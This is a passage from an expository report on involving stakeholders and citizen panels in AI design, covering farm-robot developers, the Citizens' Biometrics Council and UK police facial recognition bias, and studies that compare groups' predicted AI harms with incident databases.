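These choices matter a great deal for unforeseeable behaviour. The care home's robot woke the resident because of what it was learning to optimise, and in most of these projects she could have discussed only its voice and screen. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about designing AI, and a team that participants had talked out of using AI might never have written one.

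Scenario studies do somewhat better on the same scale. Of the 56 studies in Barnett and colleagues' review that involved participants, 21 consulted them, 17 collaborated with them and five let them own the process.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Most of them had wanted to give participants more power, but lacked the time, the money or their managers' support. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one admitted, adding that this was better than nothing. Another was "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted. Often the employer had already decided to use AI, and participants could discuss only how to use it. One researcher got selected participants to train models to make decisions in their place, because volunteers couldn't vote a hundred times a day. This saves time, but a model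 trained on someone's past choices is a poor way to find out what they would object to in behaviour they have never seen.

### Who gets a say in farm robots

Ayris and colleagues approached 24 developers of robots for British crop farming, in companies and universities, and interviewed the 11 who agreed. All 11 had involved farmers or growers in their work. Five had involved large agricultural companies and three had involved insurers, but only one had involved agricultural workers such as fruit pickers. None mentioned rural communities or the people who eat the food.

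Developers often used "end user" to mean the farmer who would buy the robot, even if somebody else would work beside it. Four mentioned language barriers, and one was starting to interview workers with a translator present. When Ayris and colleagues asked developers whom they would like to involve in future, two named agricultural workers and three named nobody. Most found their farmers through networks and industry events, which probably favours those who already like new technology. The sample of 11 is small, but it included nearly half the developers that the researchers could identify.

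Six developers considered it good practice to involve people early, and one recommended asking customers what they want before the project starts. But much of the useful advice came later, when farmers could see a machine. After the first run of one large robot, the farmers said "pretty much straight away" that it looked ridiculous. Another team gave its technology to a farmer for about a week, but only in the project's final year. This is a small-scale example of Collingridge's dilemma, since the farmer had something definite to criticise just as the money for changing it was running out.

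The developers wanted to understand farmers' problems, settle technical details such as how to cut a crop, and give buyers confidence in the machine, but they did not mention ethical reasons for involving anyone. Ayris and colleagues regret this, and compare most of the methods with what the planner Sherry Arnstein called tokenism. The farmers still had influence, because a developer who ignored them might sell no robots. Developers lose no sales by leaving out pickers, but a picker may know that people often kneel between the rows, where a robot's sensors may not detect them. That information is at least as important as a farmer's opinion of the machine's looks.

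### Participation-washing and the duty to respond

Mona Sloane and colleagues have warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate without giving them power over it. In Delgado and colleagues' summary of the argument, participation can be work, consultation or justice. People who label training data, for example, help build a system, but that alone gives them no say in its purpose. Abeba Birhane and colleagues similarly distinguish projects that use participants to improve an algorithm or a process from those in which a group explores its own needs. They also point out that there are no agreed minimum standards for participation, which makes it hard to prove or disprove that a particular company is participation-washing.

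Some critics use the term "pseudo-participation" when people only choose among options that experts have already defined. In many of the traditions that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, people are fully empowered only if they can decide both what to build and how to reach that decision. The SPICE workshops would not meet this standard, because the funder wrote the criteria and a panel applied them. However, Delgado and colleagues don't think every project has to transfer ownership to its participants.

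Stakeholders may not need ownership to produce a requirement. The SPICE participants spent a day and a half giving their views and had no vote, but the panel turned two of their concerns into tasks, and the team couldn't get its funding without satisfying the panel. A group that spends a year designing a system together may achieve less if a manager can discard the result. It is therefore worth asking who has to answer the participants in any consultation, and what happens if that person doesn't.

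This is especially important when nobody can foresee the system's behaviour, because the framework then relies on people to watch what happens and change course. That works only if someone has the power to change course and is required to use it. EPSRC could withhold its own funding from SPICE, but a private investor could have paid for the same balloon without any stage-gate review. Under AREA, a team may end up reviewing itself, and AI companies that consult the public usually decide for themselves what to do with the answers. Even a city government can lack the power to act on its own warnings, as San Francisco did with robotaxis.

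The hospital could avoid this by agreeing on a response before it buys the robots. Its contract could name a manager who must take them out of service within an hour if they block a bed, and let the hospital return them without penalty if it keeps happening. The porter could then report a blocked corridor to someone who had to act, whatever made the robot stop there.

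## Citizen panels: what people chosen by lot can specify

Members of a citizen panel usually have no direct connection to the system they discuss, unlike a hospital porter who finds a robot blocking the corridor. Organisers recruit them from the general public, teach them about a technology over several days and ask what society should allow. Few of them could say how a particular machine might fail, but they can still set rules for the people who run it.

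### From invitation to reply

In the classic design, organisers write to random households and draw the panel by lot from those who answer, often adjusting the draw so that the mix of ages, places and incomes resembles the country's. This stops sponsors from picking their friends, but chance can leave out small groups. If a group makes up 4 per cent of the population, a purely random panel of 50 has about a 13 per cent chance of including nobody from it (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13).

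Some organisers therefore recruit to quotas instead of by lot. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body for data and AI, did this in 2020 for its panel on biometric technologies, which identify people by features such as their faces, voices and fingerprints. Peppin (2021) explains in *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* that an agency recruited members by age, ethnicity, disability, attitudes to data and several other factors, partly because these technologies affect some groups more than others. Once recruited, the panel worked much like one chosen by lot.

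Institute staff next prepared a briefing from news articles, research and companies' own publicity, summarising some of it, while a group of outside experts advised on balance. Members then questioned police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. They deliberated in small groups with professional facilitators, then made recommendations. Some panels vote on a single list, but the Council's groups each wrote their own statements, so Peppin warns against reading them as a consensus.

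In the last step, the reply, whoever has power over the technology says what they will do about each recommendation. The Institute had no power over the police or anyone else who used biometrics, so a useful reply had to come from regulators and ministers.

A users' workshop on police facial recognition would include detectives, image analysts and the supplier's engineers. They could explain what an officer does when a search returns six possible faces, and would produce a list of functions for the engineers to build. A citizen panel consists mostly of people the police might search for. It advises governments and managers on when anyone may use the system, who supervises that use, and what happens to a person the system misidentifies.

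### What the Biometrics Council recommended

Fifty people from around Bristol and Manchester spent 60 hours considering what is or isn't OK in the use of biometric technologies. Each city's group was to meet for three weekends. The pandemic interrupted them in March 2020, and they finished by video call that autumn. Three smaller groups, for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, met before and after the main workshops to suggest topics and review the findings.

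The Council produced 31 statements, a few of which repeat each other. They contain three kinds of material.

| Kind | Examples | Does it depend on predicting the system's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of harm | Thieves could steal data that people cannot change, such as a retinal scan. Inaccurate systems will cost public trust. | Yes |
| Limits on use | No large-scale use before there are laws. At least 99 per cent accuracy for the police. Companies must destroy the data of customers who leave. | Hardly |
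| Oversight and redress | A licensing body with the power to punish. A "Biometrics Officer" in every company that uses the technology. Compensation when companies do wrong. | No |

None of the 31 is only a prediction. When members predicted harm, they did so to justify a limit or a rule. This is partly because they were asked what is OK, which people naturally answer with permissions and prohibitions. A panel asked "What will go wrong?" might have produced a very different list.

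Many of the statements aren't yet requirements. "We need to prevent bias", for example, doesn't specify what would count as preventing it, whereas anyone can check whether a company has a Biometrics Officer. Some of the statements also conflict. One specifies 99 per cent accuracy in police use and 95 per cent elsewhere, while another specifies 100 per cent everywhere, so an official who wanted to adopt them would have to choose between them.

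### Police facial recognition after 2020

British police use facial recognition in two ways. In a live deployment, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In a retrospective search, an officer compares a picture, for example from a shop camera or a phone, with custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, police run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month against some 19 million custody images on the Police National Database.

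The database has had this function since 2013, with an upgrade in 2021. The government commissioned the test only in the winter of 2023 and published the results in December 2025. For the test, the National Physical Laboratory measured how often the algorithm returned a false match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the rates as 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men.

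These rates don't apply to every search. The Home Office says the bias appears in "a limited set of circumstances", and The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) says it affects some settings of the system. A false match also doesn't automatically lead to an arrest, because a trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check every face the system returns.

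Those checks have not always worked. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays The Guardian's account, adds that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, and that inspectors found custody images the police should have deleted.

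The Council's discussions can be compared with these findings at the three levels of harm, mechanism and trigger.

| What members said in 2020 | What came out in 2025 and 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is "not up to scratch" for people with darker skin, and errors can hurt people. | Far more false matches for Black and Asian people on some settings | Harm, and the technical part of the mechanism |
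| The people using it may share the prejudice that gets young Black men stopped. | Some investigators made too few checks before acting on a match. | Part of the mechanism: members expected prejudice, inspectors found ignorance and haste |
| Nobody knows where the data goes or how long it stays there. | Police kept custody images too long. | Harm |
| (Nothing similar in Peppin's account) | Police forces asked to keep a biased version of the system. | No match on the trigger |

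The last row comes from Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which reports that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A detective at a users' workshop might well have predicted this, since anyone who has had to close a case with no suspects knows the appeal of a longer list of names. The Council's members had heard from police strategists but had never worked as detectives themselves.

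Members were also too hopeful about human oversight. Many wanted a person to check the machine's decisions, and one thought the combination would be "safer, stronger, more resilient and robust" than either alone. In practice, an officer who treats a match as evidence provides very little check on the machine.

All of this behaviour was foreseeable in 2020. Researchers had already shown that many leading facial recognition systems were less accurate for ethnic minorities and women, and the Council heard about their work. But nobody had published a test of this algorithm on the kind of search the police run. In one of its statements, the Council said that systems need to be accurate at the outset and asked developers to "trial it more thoroughly", which would have dealt with the problem whatever its cause. In a document for its later consultation, the Home Office similarly concluded that national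 standards should ensure testing before deployment.

### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

The biased system could meet the 99 per cent limit, which looks like the Council's most testable statement. The Home Office says the algorithm found the person in the picture in over 99 per cent of searches if that person was in the database. That figure concerns people the police have already photographed. It does not measure how likely the system is to show a detective the face of a woman who has never been arrested, or her neighbour's.

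Live facial recognition can also pass if accuracy is calculated differently. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, or 99.5 per cent. Another measure divides the false alerts by the number of people who walked past. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports one false match among more than 500,000 faces scanned in a trial on London's railways. By that measure the cameras were almost perfect, but they led directly to no arrests, and they would have scored even better switched off because they would have made no false matches.

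Members had heard experts explain false positives, false negatives and how the threshold for a match can vary. They had the information needed for a better limit, but nobody turned their number into a measure. An analyst could have proposed that when the person in the picture is not in the database, no more than one search in a thousand may return a face, and that this must hold separately for men and women of every ethnic group. One in a thousand is only an illustration, and the Council could have argued about it, but a rate of 9.9 per cent would be almost a hundred times higher. The limit would also have stopped the forces from choosing the biased version.

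### Who replied, and when

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, was the first official body to take up the Council's work. In November 2022 it brought 30 members back to discuss its planned guidance on biometric data. Biometric Update's *UK Citizens Biometrics Council says ICO guidance is a step* reports that the members saw significant progress, but doubted that the regulator could enforce the guidance and suggested new laws. The ICO later acknowledged, in a statement quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the Public* (2023), that members had helped it frame what the law expects of organisations.

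Their doubts about enforcement were reasonable. When the test results came out, the ICO complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Guidance can't do much about a fault the regulator hasn't heard of, so a duty to publish test results, or at least to send them to the regulator, would have been more useful. The Council's calls for openness point towards such a duty.

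The regulator did become more active. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes audits of police forces and mentions that Essex Police had paused its live cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. The pause is a small example of what the Council wanted, although the force made the decision itself. Infosecurity Magazine's later article *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better with the rules for live cameras than for retrospective searches.

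Ministers took longer, announcing the government's plans in November 2026 in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), more than five years after the Institute published the Council's recommendations.

| The Council's recommendation | The government's plan in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| An independent body with "teeth" | A new watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force in extreme cases |
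| Specific legislation, with regular reviews | A specific law and a legal code of practice |
| Remove racial bias before use | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race; a new search algorithm for forces from 2027 |
| No large-scale use until the law is in place | The law is still to come, but the government has already paid to triple the number of live facial recognition vans |

The plan closely resembles the Council's list, but the order is different. Members wanted the law first, and Collingridge's dilemma explains why the order matters. The Home Office can now cite arrests, including 173 from a pilot in Croydon, and any watchdog that wants to stop the cameras will have to justify losing the arrests they would have led to.

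The resemblance also doesn't prove that the Council had much influence. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) credits a public consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults and discussions with under-represented groups. Regulators and judges had criticised the existing law before the Council reported. The Council's recommendations did help to shape guidance in 2022, and some may become binding on the police after the new law passes.

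### What the briefing puts in

The Council predicted biased facial recognition largely because experts had told it that facial recognition was biased. Members heard that training data often contained too few minority faces, and that systems which do well in the laboratory can do worse in the street. When people name a known risk after such a briefing, they show that they understood it and thought it important. This is useful to a government deciding what to regulate, but it doesn't show that people can foresee risks themselves.

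Other remarks are harder to explain this way. One member had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and said that a phone never recognised their fingerprint reliably. They added that the condition can also bring Bell's palsy, which paralyses part of the face, so facial recognition was "a no-no as well". Another worried that voice recognition would infer their sexuality from a lisp, as strangers had done all their life. A third had been to a climate protest and wondered whether that could put someone on a watchlist. Each described a specific way a system could fail or harm somebody, and the first two drew on their own bodies. Random selection would rarely pick someone with Guillain-Barré syndrome, so these contributions depended on luck or careful recruitment.

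Panel members also draw on the news, which organisers do not control. Members of the LGBTQI+ group noticed that the Council talked more about racial injustice than about prejudice against gay and transgender people. Peppin suggests that one reason may be the Black Lives Matter protests, which were in the headlines at the time. Several members also drew a favourable example from the pandemic, comparing biometrics with contact tracing, which they had accepted because it protected people.

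The Council's two groups, in Bristol and Manchester, followed the same programme, and Peppin found no notable differences between the themes they discussed. This suggests that a second panel would raise similar concerns if it received the same briefing, but it can't show how far the briefing produced those concerns. To find out, organisers could have told the Bristol group about racial bias and the Manchester group about data theft, then compared what each group added. They could also have asked every member to write down what might go wrong before any expert spoke.

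Some projects do something easier and measure opinion before and after. The Bristol swarm researchers gave firefighters the same questions twice. In deliberative polling, a method associated with Stanford University, researchers survey a large group before and after its members discuss a subject. This comparison can show that people changed their minds, but researchers can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion without another group that gets a different briefing or none.

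Unbriefed opinions don't reflect what the public wants any more faithfully than briefed ones. In a 2025 Home Office survey that POST cites, 64 per cent of people supported police use of facial recognition and 11 per cent opposed it. Answers to a yes-or-no question about police use give an engineer almost nothing to build or test. The Council's members also saw the technology's value for public safety, but after 60 hours they could say which conditions their support depended on.

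### When AI companies ask the public

The Council dealt with technology that many organisations use. AI companies have also begun to consult people about their own products. For *Going public*, Groves (2023) conducted interviews in 2022 and early 2023 with nine people who worked on this inside commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts. The interviewees mentioned 19 methods, from surveys to citizens' juries, but most companies used such methods occasionally and without agreed standards.

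Groves also describes several public exercises. In 2019 the Royal Society of Arts and Google DeepMind ran a jury of 25 to 29 people on the benefits and risks of letting algorithms make decisions. In 2022 Meta worked with Stanford on a deliberative poll of several thousand people from more than 30 countries. Participants discussed policies against bullying and harassment on Meta's services, but not changes to a particular algorithm, such as the one that orders the news feed. An adviser to the project thought Meta could have given participants more power over the decision. In May 2023 OpenAI offered grants for democratic ways to decide what rules its systems should follow.

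None of these exercises can easily be traced to a change in a product. Several of Groves's interviewees were reluctant to give details, probably for commercial reasons. Others explained why little would change. Product teams had deadlines, and one practitioner said "their goal is to ship product". The people who organised consultations often worked in separate departments from those who built the models. Companies frequently consulted lawyers, doctors or teachers instead of the public, under contracts that kept the discussion confidential and gave the company ownership of the results. A member of the public who gives a company good advice under such terms may never learn what it did with the advice, whereas an inspector can at least check how a police force responds to learning of bias in its software.

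One practitioner gave a better reason for not consulting people. They said they already knew their language model needed serious work on truthfulness, and would otherwise have spent much more time on consultation. A company does not need a citizens' jury to learn that people dislike false answers, but it could use one to decide what the model should do when it is unsure, since cautious and impatient users will want different things.

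Anthropic offers a clearer case of public input reaching a model. Its models learn partly from a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. Groves objected that the public had no say in it, but that has since changed slightly. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. The following year, Anthropic added one principle from this exercise, on being accessible to people with disabilities, to those it used for a product, the Claude 3 models.

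Groves's interviewees doubted that public participation could work at all for general-purpose models. One of them said that a medical device has "this very specific intended use", which a general-purpose model lacks. That is a serious problem for a workshop that needs people to picture the system, but it may be less serious for a panel. The Biometrics Council also faced a technology with many uses, from opening a phone to searching a crowd, and treated those uses differently. Members were relaxed about proving their own identity to a bank and much stricter about the police identifying them in the street. A panel could likewise decide that a chatbot may help someone draft a complaint to their landlord but must not send it without asking. The developer could then test every new version of the model against that rule.

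## How much groups foresee: predicted harms and recorded incidents

The Biometrics Council's members predicted biased facial recognition after experts had told them about it. A single panel can't show how well groups foresee failures in general. For that, researchers need predictions from many people and a record of what later went wrong. They also need to measure breadth (how many different concerns a group names), accuracy (how many of those concerns match later failures) and false alarms (the concerns that match none) separately.

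Suppose two groups discuss a hospital's delivery robot before it arrives. One lists 40 concerns and the other lists ten. Over the next year the robot fails in five ways. The first group predicted four of them and the second predicted three. The first group listed four times as many concerns but predicted only one more failure, and it had 36 false alarms against the second group's seven. The longer list may still be worth making if the extra failure would have hurt somebody and the 36 false alarms took an afternoon to check.

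Most studies measure only the breadth of concerns a group raises, probably because researchers can count them straight away. Measuring how accurate those concerns were takes years and depends on somebody recording the failures.

### Counting concerns

In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) collected descriptions of 745 tools that American government bodies used to make or support decisions. Up to five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read each description, rated whether the tool could harm society and explained their rating. Software sorted the explanations into topics, which the researchers grouped into 21 broader ones. The workers wrote between 2019 and early 2022, before ChatGPT, and some of the tools were little more than spreadsheets. The study is therefore out of date as a picture of AI, but its counts still show how much each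 extra person adds to what a group foresees.

| Reviewers | Average number of topics | Added by the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.9 |

Five reviewers covered about three times as many topics as one. (Barnett and Diakopoulos write "4 times" in their discussion, but these averages give 2.9.)

However, a topic isn't always a concern. Three of the 21 topics only record whether the reviewer felt positive, negative or neutral about the tool. For a tool that estimated the economic damage from climate change, one reviewer mentioned the environment and financial costs and gave a positive opinion. The next four added bias, a neutral opinion, efficiency, privacy and decision making. Only some of these are things that could go wrong. Barnett and Diakopoulos concede that the gain may be "potentially just cognitive volume".

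Some reviewers thought further ahead than a designer might. One tool picked out factories for inspection, and reviewers pointed out that workers could lose their jobs, health insurance and peace of mind if a factory were closed unnecessarily. But the reviewers did not clearly raise several problems that ethicists had already listed, including algorithms whose reasoning nobody can follow, slow changes to society as a whole, and the difficulty of working out who is responsible for a bad decision. Barnett and Diakopoulos attribute this partly to the short descriptions and partly to the question they asked.

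Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked people about general-purpose AI instead of particular tools. They recruited 295 Americans in equal numbers from ten combinations of age and ethnic group. Participants read about an imaginary "Tech-X" that closely resembled ChatGPT, and about a version five to ten years more advanced, with expert knowledge and a connection to the internet and other devices. Much of the advanced version's description already fitted AI products by 2026. Each participant chose one use for the technology, then described the harm it might do if misused and if it worked badly.

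| Harm | Named it for misuse | Named it for poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Manipulation of people | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Data security and privacy | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Incorrect output | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Over-reliance | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Human extinction | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Help for criminals | 4.1% | 2.7% |

Mun and colleagues report that participants named harms that complement experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in institutions. But their results do not list fake sexual images of real people separately among the common harms, although such images now make up a large part of the incident records. The study's design may explain this, because participants mostly chose helpful uses, most often in medicine, and someone thinking about diagnosis has little reason to think of fake nude pictures. The same people might have named the problem at once if asked what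 a teenager could do with an image generator.

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union each write a story of about 300 words in which generative AI harms the news. They told participants to be creative, specific, believable and plausible, and offered a bonus for the best stories. The stories are set five years ahead, in about 2028, so nobody can check them yet, and Kieslich and colleagues did not intend them as predictions.

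A follow-up paper, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), ranked such impacts for policymakers. Severity counted for 40 per cent of the score, and plausibility, scale and effects on vulnerable people for 20 per cent each. A severe impact could therefore rank high even if few readers found it likely. New participants then suggested who should do what about ten of the impacts. The raw count overstated their range of ideas, because they made about 48 suggestions for each impact but only about 23 remained after the researchers merged duplicates and removed ideas that no policy could carry out.

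### The chance that nobody mentions it

If each participant independently has a probability p of naming a particular concern, the chance that nobody in a group of n names it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of people who would name it (p) | 5 people | 20 people | 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mun and colleagues' survey gives real values for p. About 4 per cent of participants mentioned help for criminals when asked about misuse, so in a workshop of 20 similar people there would be a 43 per cent chance that nobody mentioned it. In a survey of 295, someone almost certainly would. Adding participants works very well for concerns like this one, which a few people in any large group will have.

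Adding participants does not help with the bottom row of the table, because a larger group foresees more only when some people know things that others don't. In 1960 nobody knew that CFCs would destroy ozone, so a meeting of six thousand people would have been no more likely to mention it than a meeting of six.

The formula is also too optimistic about many real groups, because people who work together tend to know about, and miss, the same problems. Suppose an organiser invites 20 people from each of three care homes. Each home has a 5 per cent chance of having had a certain problem, and if it has, all its staff know. The chance that none of the 60 participants raises the problem is then 0.95³, or 86 per cent, not the 5 per cent the formula gives. Conversation can raise or lower that chance. A confident manager may keep everyone talking about batteries all afternoon, or one carer's story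 about a fall may remind three others of something they would never have mentioned alone.

p can also differ from person to person. Suppose only the night carers know that a resident lies awake at three, and they make up 5 per cent of a large staff. A random group of twenty employees has a 36 per cent chance of missing this fact, and a group of sixty day staff will always miss it. Including one night carer who speaks up reduces that chance to zero. An organiser who can afford a few more participants should therefore ask what sort of person the group lacks before inviting more of the same.

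### Developers' concerns and 874 incidents

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, come closest to measuring accuracy. They interviewed 16 people who build products on top of pretrained models, for about an hour each, and identified eight concerns. Another 86 practitioners then rated the importance of each concern on a five-point scale. Two of the researchers also sorted all 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, as of 13 January 2025, into the same eight concerns. This database collects public reports of deployed AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. A case could count towards several concerns, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

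| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance (of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Data used to train the original model | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Reliability and robustness | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
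| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The three concerns rated least important were the most common in the incidents, while the three rated most important appeared in few of them. Unintended use and over-reliance came last in importance but appeared in almost a third of the cases. In a typical case, a company let software decide whom to dismiss without anyone checking its decisions. In 15.1 per cent of all cases, people relied on an unreliable system in a way nobody had intended.

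Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. The survey is weak evidence for this, because even the lowest average importance rating was 4.21 out of 5, only 0.35 below the highest, and 81 per cent of respondents called unintended use very or extremely important. Importance ratings also don't show what developers expect to happen. A developer at a bank may rate data leaks highly because one leak could ruin the bank, even if the developer expects none. The interviews give better support, since only six of the 16 developers raised unintended use.

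The data concerns may still have been justified. Journalists and users can see that a system has produced a racist answer, but they can seldom tell which training data caused it. The table will therefore usually list an incident caused by bad data as harmful output. Raising these concerns may also have prevented some incidents.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers sorted incidents only into concerns that developers had named. This method can show which of those concerns came up most often, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that no developer had thought of. The concerns are also very broad. "Reliability" includes self-driving cars that ran red lights, while 13 of the 16 interviewees worked on software that handles language. The red-light incidents are effectively counted as foreseen even if a developer who raised reliability was worried about a chatbot inventing facts.

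These developers also spoke after many of the incidents had become public. One of them listed hallucination, racist output and stolen data as problems "we have faced". Another admitted to dealing with "basically the problems that I see" and not with unexpected ones. The study therefore found a patchy match between what developers knew of past failures and the record of them, but it did not test how well they could foresee new ones.

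Gao and colleagues found no new themes after the thirteenth interview. Researchers call this saturation and often take it as a sign that they have talked to enough people. By the formula above, however, a concern held by one in twenty such developers has a 44 per cent chance of never coming up in 16 interviews. The list of themes will also look complete if it omits a concern that no developer has.

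### What incident records count and miss

Every measure of accuracy depends on the record of failures, and incident databases are an unrepresentative sample of what goes wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public repository. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, far more than any other cause, and much of it involved deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. Deepfakes are common, but they also make good news stories, and Li and colleagues warn that people may over-report sensational and easily understood cases.

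Other failures rarely reach a database. Companies usually don't have to publish the faults they find while designing and testing their models. Employees and students who use AI against the rules have reason to hide it. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so they leave out harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. A workshop participant who says "people will forget how to do this themselves" may therefore be right even if the prediction never matches a recorded incident.

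The databases can also include unconfirmed harm. In one case, a chatbot persuaded somebody to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether this was the wrong decision, so Li and colleagues assumed it was and recorded serious harm. That assumption is reasonable for mapping possible dangers, but it is a problem for testing predictions against what actually happened.

Li and colleagues recorded "unanticipated use", in which a developer fails to foresee a plausible use of the system, only six times. This low count doesn't show that developers foresaw nearly everything, because news reports rarely describe what a developer had considered beforehand. A reader usually can't tell whether the developer missed something, ignored it, or knew about it and went ahead.

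Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, sorted 1,331 incidents involving children. The most common specific harm to an individual child was sexualisation, with 316 cases, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. They warn against concluding that sexualisation is the bigger problem. A fake nude picture that goes round a school leads to police reports and headlines, which a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot usually does not.

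The list of possible harms to the individual child also includes desensitisation and stigmatisation, but no cases of either were recorded. We can infer little from this about whether children suffer them, because each incident could have only one code for harm to the child. If a girl's classmates shared a fake picture of her, for example, the case could be coded as sexualisation but not also as stigmatisation.

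The choice of database also matters. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Li and colleagues had excluded the OECD's monitor from their own study because it gathers cases automatically and defines an incident more broadly. A group that had predicted harm to children could therefore seem far more or far less perceptive depending on which database the scorer used.

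People reading the same reports disagree about causes. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement between two coders on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The coders reached 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for how the system had failed, so a match between a prediction and a recorded incident is somewhat more trustworthy when it concerns the harm than when it concerns how the system failed.

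Incident records are still good at showing who gets hurt. Most of the generative AI incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the victims had been using the system. A workshop of only users might have represented the victims in the earlier collection fairly well, but it would leave out most of those in the newer one.

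### Reading predictions with hindsight

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, observe that failures can be hard to foresee and still look predictable afterwards. This makes it difficult to score a group's concerns fairly, because a scorer who knows what happened will read a vague remark generously, especially if the remark only has to match the harm.

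Gao and colleagues' figures imply that generous scoring would credit a group that wrote only "it might be unreliable" with foreseeing 50.3 per cent of the incidents in the database, even before it knew what the system was. Adding "people might misuse it" would raise the score further. The group would be very accurate by this measure and raise no false alarms, but it would have given the engineers nothing they could use.

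Li and colleagues' list of harms raises the same difficulty. Of the 41 types of harm they found, 40 had already appeared in other researchers' lists. This overlap does not by itself show that researchers foresaw almost all the harms, because Li and colleagues started with those lists and used them to interpret the incidents, and one research team had tested its list on past incidents.

The one new harm was AI-written work flooding places meant for human work. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped taking submissions online. Researchers had warned for years that AI might devalue human creativity, but Li and colleagues counted the flood as a miss because those warnings were about slow changes in society, not editors receiving thousands of bad stories. Looser scoring would count it as a match and raise the total to 41 out of 41. The stricter reading is more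 useful, since a magazine that had foreseen the flood could have capped submissions, while a general worry about creativity would have given it nothing specific to act on.

Researchers could guard against hindsight by mixing real failures with invented ones. Scorers would receive a group's concerns and, say, ten failures, five of them real, and would mark the matches without knowing which failures had happened. "It might be unreliable" would match nearly all ten, whereas "It'll stand there waiting for some call centre" would match only a failure in which the robot stood waiting, so it deserves much more credit for matching a real one. None of the studies described here used such a test.

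### Prompting people with past failures

Boyarskaya and colleagues looked for "failures of imagination" in 35 papers written for NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference that had just begun to require a statement of each paper's possible effects on society. The phrase comes from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for visions of the future too limited to capture what is coming. Some researchers thought of harm only as war or mass disaster. Others wrote that any harm would be the fault of whoever misused their work. One team wrote that if its method failed, it would confuse engineers but have no negative consequences for society.

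Boyarskaya and colleagues give an example of how a new use can make a tool's errors more harmful. Developers first built general tools for detecting positive and negative feelings in text so that companies could analyse product reviews. People later used such tools to predict whether somebody was suicidal. A developer who had pictured only product reviews would have seen no reason to worry about a missed case.

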